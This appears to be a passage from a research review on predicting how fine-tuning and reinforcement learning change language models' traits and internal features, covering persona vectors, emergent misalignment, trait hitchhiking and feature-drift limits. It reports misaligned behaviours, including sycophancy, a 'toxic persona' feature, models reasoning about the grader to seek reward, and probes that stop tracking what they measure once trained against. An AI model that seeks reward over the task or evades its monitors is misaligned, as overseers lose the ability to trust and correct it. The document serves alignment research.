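In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) forecast changes in a model's character, including traits such as "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. For each trait, they prompted a model to show it and then to avoid it, and took the difference between the average activations as the trait's vector. They found these vectors before the fine-tuning they wanted to explain.

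They used the vectors in two ways. After fine-tuning models on flawed answers, they measured how far the activations had moved along each vector. The shift had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the models then showed the trait. This is a diagnosis, because it requires the finished model. Their forecast needs only the old model and the training data:

projection difference = average projection of the dataset's answers − average projection of the model's own answers,

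where both sets of answers respond to the same prompts, and the projection measures how far an activation points along the trait's vector. Suppose the dataset's answers average 3.5 on the sycophancy vector and the model's own answers average 1.0. The difference of 2.5 suggests that training will make the model more sycophantic. If the model's own answers also averaged 3.5, the forecast would be little change.

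Chen and colleagues also tested this on real conversations that were not written to produce a trait. A model fine-tuned on samples with a high projection difference showed the trait more than one fine-tuned on random samples. The vector predicted the direction of change in runs that were not used to compute it, which the transferability score can't do. But this evidence covers only a few traits and supervised fine-tuning, and the method ranks datasets without predicting which circuits will change.

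Researchers at OpenAI worked in the opposite order. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) is about models that behave badly in many situations after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code or wrong health advice. The team compared SAE feature activity before and after fine-tuning, then steered with the features whose activity had risen most. One of them, the "toxic persona" feature, had an especially strong effect. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better.

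The team had not trained the SAE on the misaligned models, but they identified the feature after the fine-tuning it explains, so the study didn't predict how those runs would turn out. Researchers can now monitor the feature in later runs. In some of OpenAI's experiments, it became more active before the usual tests detected any misalignment, which makes it a useful early warning, though only once training has begun.

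### Extrapolating a run from its beginning

For reinforcement learning, one option is to extrapolate from the start of the training run. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the largest component of the weight change accounts for over 99% of the gain in reasoning performance and develops roughly linearly during training. This pattern appeared across eight models and seven training algorithms. AlphaRL uses it to estimate the final weight change from a short early part of the run. The method kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance and made training up to 2.5 times faster.

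This seems to conflict with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning updates are almost full-rank, meaning they have many components. Both can be true if the other components barely affect performance on the tests.

AlphaRL forecasts later checkpoints of a training run from the start of that same run. Like the forecasts Lucas criticised, its predictions could be accurate under the current policy and provide no guidance about a different one. A developer who wants to compare two rewards would therefore have to start a run with each. AlphaRL also predicts only weights, so researchers would still have to work out which features or circuits the weight change affects.

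### Which traits reinforcement learning favours

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, studies why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. A trait can be any property of a model's answers, such as their length or whether they contain reasoning about the grader. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing the training pressures that change how often a trait appears. The researchers want to replace verbal arguments about these pressures with measurements, and they verified the framework on several models and training pipelines.

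*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies a related idea from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. If training changes only how often the model gives each answer, and each answer's share grows in proportion to its reward, the equation becomes

change in average trait = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain a polite opening. These answers earn an average reward of 0.6, and the others earn 0.5. The average reward is 0.52, and the covariance between politeness and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016. After one step, the share of polite answers rises by 0.016 / 0.52, or about 3 percentage points. This is true even if politeness doesn't affect the grade and the polite answers happen to be more accurate.

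The paper demonstrates this with a simple policy that chooses from a fixed table of actions. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action, and a separate trait was correlated with that quality. Under GRPO, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A trait that none of the available actions has cannot spread this way.

The path reconstructed from the Price equation overlapped the observed one. This is weaker evidence that the equation can predict training than it may seem, because the equation needs the covariance at every step. In the example, polite answers might lose their advantage once the model becomes accurate on all questions. A calculation from the first step would then wrongly predict that politeness would keep rising.

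The same approach might still provide the forecast that Zhang and colleagues lacked for reinforcement learning, since *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* also tests traits measured in activations. Before training, a researcher could sample answers from the starting model, score them, and calculate the covariance between each SAE feature's activity and the reward. The features with the highest covariance should grow first. Applying this method to Du and colleagues' runs would test whether the growth of the formatting features was predictable. The method would miss changes in how the model processes a given answer, because the simplified equation leaves them out.

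### More varied training environments

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when reinforcement learning favours reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. It hypothesises that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training environments (the tasks and graders a model practises on) are more varied. This is because working out what the grader rewards can help with almost any task, while a narrower strategy helps only in some environments.

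A simplified example shows why. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates, divided equally among its environments. Each environment has its own trick, and an update there raises the log-odds of using that trick by 0.1. Every update in any environment raises the log-odds of a general strategy by 0.005. If all the strategies start out equally likely, the result depends on the number of environments:

| Environments | Updates in each | Gain for each trick | Gain for the general strategy |
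|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

Training on ten environments reinforces tricks specific to each environment more than the general strategy of seeking reward, but training on a hundred reinforces the general strategy more. However, careful reading and checking one's work are also general strategies, so more varied environments could make a model more capable without making it seek reward.

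In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reasoning about reward dominate by the end of training even when it starts out very rare. The variety required follows roughly a power law in the initial probability of this reasoning, since plotting one against the other on logarithmic scales gives nearly a straight line.

Evidence from full-sized training runs is mixed. The grader gap that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3 grew during training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) attempted a replication by comparing published checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, and did not find the effect. The results could differ because of how varied the training environments were, but o3 and Olmo 3 also differ in many other ways. Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one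 model on different numbers of environments with equal compute, then measuring the grader gap in each. If they recorded the size of the gap they expected before training, they would be forecasting the result of an unseen run.

### From data to internal structure

All these methods predict which existing features or traits will grow. A more ambitious goal is to predict which mechanisms training will build. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that AI alignment requires a theory that can do this. On their account, patterns in the data shape the loss landscape (the loss at every possible setting of the weights). The landscape guides training towards certain internal structures, and these determine how the model behaves on new inputs. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, so testing them on similar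 data may not reveal which mechanism a network has.

Their mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed to explain how models such as neural networks generalise. The theory compares regions of weight space by their Bayesian posterior probability, which combines how well the weights fit the data with how large a volume of weights fits about that well. For a region around a solution u, and n training examples,

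−log Z ≈ n · loss(u) + λ(u) · log n,

where Z is proportional to the region's posterior probability. The local learning coefficient, λ(u), measures the complexity of the solution. Simpler solutions have a lower λ because they occupy broader basins, where many nearby settings of the weights work almost equally well.

Suppose a simple mechanism has a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 30. With 10,000 examples, the simple mechanism's first term is 100 higher but its second is 184 lower, so its total is lower and the posterior favours it. With 30,000 examples, its first term is 300 higher and its second is 206 lower, so the posterior favours the complex one. More data of the same kind can therefore replace one mechanism with another. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about cases where the simple mechanism is misaligned and the complex one is what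 the developers intended.

Most results in the theory concern Bayesian inference, and gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights. The paper says the theory has still been a useful guide to how structure develops in real networks, but it is a position paper and does not forecast the outcome of a particular training run.

Susceptibilities turn this theory into a measurement for individual components. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Small Language Models with Susceptibilities*, asked how a component would respond if the training data shifted slightly, for example towards computer code. They defined

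χ = −nβ · Cov(φ, ΔL).

Here φ is a quantity that depends on one component, such as the loss when only one attention head's weights vary. ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old data, and β is a constant. The researchers can estimate the covariance without retraining the model, by sampling many settings of the weights near the trained ones.

In a simple example, a network has a single weight, w, and φ is w itself. The loss is (w − 1)²/2 on the old data and 2(w − 2)² on the new data. If nβ is 100, the sampled values of w have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01, the covariance is −0.04, and χ is 4. The predicted w after replacing 1% of the old data is therefore about 1.04, and the best value is 1.039. The predicted w after replacing half the data is 3, but the best value is 1.8. Like the estimated relations in Leeper and Zha's simulations, a susceptibility may be reliable only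 for modest changes.

Baker and colleagues measured how susceptible each attention head in a 3-million-parameter transformer was to different kinds of text. The pattern of susceptibilities separated induction heads from heads that handle common short phrases, and the researchers didn't have to specify beforehand what each head does. This result describes an existing model, so to test whether susceptibilities can predict what training will change, researchers would have to retrain the model on slightly shifted data and compare each head's actual change with its susceptibility.

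### Training that holds features in place

Developers could also limit how much training changes the features, so that they don't need a forecast. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Weights to Features* while fine-tuning models on a series of tasks. They wanted to stop the models from forgetting earlier tasks, but limiting feature changes might also help explanations stay valid.

They used a frozen SAE and defined the drift of a feature as the average absolute change in its activity. In the simpler version of the method, the features that the current task uses may change freely, while each of the others incurs a penalty proportional to

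max(0, drift − limit)².

If the limit is 0.10, a drift of 0.08 adds no penalty, while a drift of 0.15 adds a penalty of 0.0025. A second term pushes the features relevant to the current task to change by at least a minimum amount, so that the model doesn't satisfy the limits by learning nothing. Another version stores activations from 200 examples of each earlier task and penalises changes in any feature on those examples.

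The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. "Learning" is the score on each task just after training on it, and "final" is the score after the whole series.

| Model and tasks | No protection: learning / final | Limits, no stored data: learning / final | Limits on stored examples: learning / final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, eight varied tasks | 0.564 / 0.379 | 0.580 / 0.539 | 0.570 / 0.559 |
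| Gemma-2 9B, ten biomedical tasks | 0.667 / 0.482 | 0.635 / 0.501 | 0.662 / 0.620 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, eight varied tasks | 0.607 / 0.556 | 0.620 / 0.575 | 0.613 / 0.601 |

Limits on features reduced the learning score by at most 0.032, on the biomedical tasks without stored data, and did not reduce it on the varied tasks. Protecting individual weights could reduce it far more. When Ning and colleagues made that protection strong enough for Gemma to keep 99% of its scores on the varied tasks, its learning score fell to 0.412. They attribute this to the many unrelated features that share each weight. Tightening the feature limits from the 90th to the 80th percentile of normal drift made training unstable and lowered the final score from 0.538 to 0.420.

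Ning and colleagues measured task performance, so their results don't show whether a circuit or probe from before training would still work. An average drift of 0.05 could mean that a feature changed by 1 on 5% of tokens and stayed the same on the rest. Even a feature that keeps the same value on every token can gain a new effect if later layers change, as the backtracking direction did in Ward and colleagues' reasoning model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that using a probe as a training target can stop it from tracking what it measured, so developers should also be careful about which measurements they include in the training objective. Researchers could test whether limits on drift preserve explanations by fine-tuning one copy of a model with the limits and one without, then running the original circuits and probes on both.
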